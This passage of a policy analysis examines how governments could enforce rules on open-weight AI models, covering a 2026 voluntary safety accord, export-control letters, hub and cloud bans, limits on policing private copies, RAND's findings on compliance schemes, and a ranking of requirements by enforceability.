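On 29 September, six large companies signed a separate accord with the president. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In Axios's summary, the companies would police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

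Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made commitments, and that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

The accord will be most useful for open-weight models if the auditors examine how Meta and Nvidia decide which weights to publish. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

### Export controls and published weights

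Export controls have already taken two AI models offline. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). About two weeks later, the company got limited permission to release Mythos 5 (Kitson, 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*).

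An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the order was an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first consulting the public. The legal site Lawfare adds that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers still disagree about whether sending someone a model's answer is an export.

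The letter worked because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, it could have stopped offering its own service in June, but every other copy would have kept running. The letter did not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.2 four days later.

American export rules also largely exclude information that anyone can obtain and share freely. In January 2025, the Biden administration created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models but left out published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration has not enforced that control, according to ChinaTalk.

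The US government could try to act before an American developer publishes a model's weights. This would be legally untested, and the developer might argue in court that publishing weights is protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the US constitution protects computer source code as speech. It is unclear whether that protection extends to weights, which are billions of learned numbers.

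Licensing downloads would be no easier. Just Security points out that developers would have to check each user's identity, which would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States.

The government would need other tools against a Chinese developer. One is the Entity List, which restricts what companies can export to a listed firm. Listing the developer could make American chips harder for it to buy, but would not by itself forbid Americans to download its models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October no such listing had followed the accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models. Treasury sanctions could go further by barring Americans from dealing with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

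### Whether a ban could work through hubs and clouds

MacCarthy makes the strongest case that governments can control open-weight models after publication. He opposes banning open-weight models in general but thinks a review must be backed by a ban on the models that fail it. Most people get models from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would avoid it, as they avoid stolen credit card numbers.

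MacCarthy quotes the opposing view from the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because the weights spread worldwide within minutes and criminals abroad would download them. MacCarthy answers that countries ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break the law.

Child abuse images are a closer comparison than guns, because anyone can make perfect copies of them for free, and the law still limits their spread. Police and online services find known images by comparing them with lists of digital fingerprints. This would work for exact copies of a banned model but not for compressed or fine-tuned versions, which hubs could look for only by testing whether a model was derived from the banned one. The images are also illegal nearly everywhere, whereas a model banned in the United States might be lawful in China, where Alibaba runs a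 large hub called ModelScope.

A ban's effect would also depend on the model's size. The example model takes up about 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight and runs on a good laptop, so its users don't need a cloud company. Just holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes in memory would take about 20 Nvidia H200 processors, which have 141 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, although a criminal group could rent it abroad and a government could buy it.

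Controls on hubs and clouds could therefore make the largest models noticeably harder to misuse, at least for people without much money. This could matter because these models are also the most capable at carrying out attacks. The benefit would shrink over time as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models and hardware gets cheaper.

A ban would mainly harm legitimate users. Just Security argues that curbing American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. Banning only models that had failed a published test would do less damage than banning models by country of origin, and adopters could at least see the reason for it.

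A milder option is for cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing, keep filters on the models they host, and close the accounts of people who attack others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also relies on the companies that provide access to models. These measures would not stop people from running private copies, but they would restore some of the monitoring that a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

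MacCarthy concedes that the main gap is abroad, where American law is hard to enforce. He proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and notes that the two countries' police already cooperate against scam centres and child abuse networks. He also wants the United States to require every model to meet safety rules as a condition of access to its market, which would give China a reason to negotiate. This requirement would put the most pressure on Chinese companies that earn money from American customers, but little on a company that publishes its weights and then leaves the American market.

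### Owners of private copies

A rule about safeguards is almost impossible to enforce once someone has a copy of an open-weight model on their own computer. An authority cannot see from outside that someone has removed the model's refusals, and searching computers for altered models would be intrusive and futile.

Authorities can still punish people who misuse their copies of a model. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, fraud and identity theft. These laws apply equally whether the model is open or closed.

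However, investigators would have less evidence. An attacker who runs a private copy of a model can delete the records of its use, which the provider of a closed model may have kept. If the attacker lives abroad, the police also need another country's help. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime gives its members a procedure for sharing evidence and requesting extradition, but neither China nor Russia has joined.

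### What enforcement needs

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines American schemes that make companies follow security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. The researchers wanted to learn how to make AI developers protect their systems, including their weights, from theft. Their lessons about compliance still apply when the developer gives the weights away.

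They found that a working scheme needs four things:

| Element | What happened when it was weak |
|---|---|
| An authority with legal power, money and expertise | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards until Congress made them enforceable in 2005 |
| Clear requirements | Officials did not update their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for over a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant |
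| Independent checks | Defence contractors vouched for their own security, and a 2019 audit found that many controls were missing |
| Consequences | The law behind the chemical scheme expired in 2023, and the agency in charge could no longer enforce it |

Enforcement also depends on how many organisations a regulator has to monitor. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers more than a million organisations, and at one point 60 investigators enforced it, about one for every 17,000 organisations. A regulator could monitor a few model hubs and large cloud companies far more closely, but it could not monitor everyone who uploads a model.

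Outside checks can also fail. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanning tools for the payment card industry missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A certificate that relied on today's backdoor scanners would have the same problem. Slow checks also cause trouble. When FedRAMP couldn't keep up with applications, some agencies used cloud services it had not approved.

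Judged by these four elements, the September accord is weak. The companies have promised internal controls and outside audits, but no authority can punish a company that breaks its promises. The AI Act has the legal power, the requirements and the fines, but its weak point is that the Commission may not have enough experts to check what developers tell it.

RAND's evidence is limited because RAND looked mainly at American schemes and had too little public data to work out which produced the best security. A national regulator can revoke a nuclear plant's licence, and the plant can't quickly move abroad, but the regulator lacks that leverage over the developer in Hangzhou, which is already in another country.

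### Requirements ranked by enforceability

The following ranking is based on whether an authority can find the responsible party, check what they did and take away something they value. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows differ only slightly.

| Rank | Requirement | Can the authority find them? | Can it check? | What can it take away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product companies verify their model's files, list its components and replace faulty versions | Yes | Yes, by audit | The right to sell the product |
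| 2 | Hubs display hashes and remove files known to be malicious | Yes, there are few large ones | Yes, largely from outside | Money, or the right to operate |
| 3 | Cloud companies identify large customers and act on abuse | Yes | Partly, from their records | Business in that country |
| 4 | Developers test for misuse and publish the results before release | Usually | Partly, by repeating tests on the weights | Access to the market |
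| 5 | Developers hold back models above a danger threshold | Usually | Only if they allow tests before release | Nearly everything at home, little abroad |
| 6 | Hubs block altered copies of a banned model | Yes | Poorly, because the hashes change | Money, or the right to operate |
| 7 | Private users leave the safeguards in place | Rarely | No | Nothing, until they commit a crime |

The first two requirements mainly protect adopters. Germany could enforce the first without China's help, and alignment with other countries would mostly save companies money. Preventing misuse depends more on the later requirements, and international agreement matters most for the fifth. If only some countries enforce it, a developer elsewhere can publish a model for everyone.

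The fourth requirement is more enforceable than it looks, because any government can download the weights after release and repeat the developer's tests. A company caught lying about its results would find it harder to sell anything in that market. This would come too late to stop the release, but it could affect whether customers and regulators trusted the developer's next one.

China could enforce the fifth requirement against the developer in Hangzhou far more easily than the EU or the United States could. Its Commerce Ministry has reportedly talked with developers about limiting public releases, which suggests that China is willing to consider using that power. An agreement on dangerous models would require China to use that power for the same reasons as other governments, and to show them enough of the test results for them to believe it had done so.
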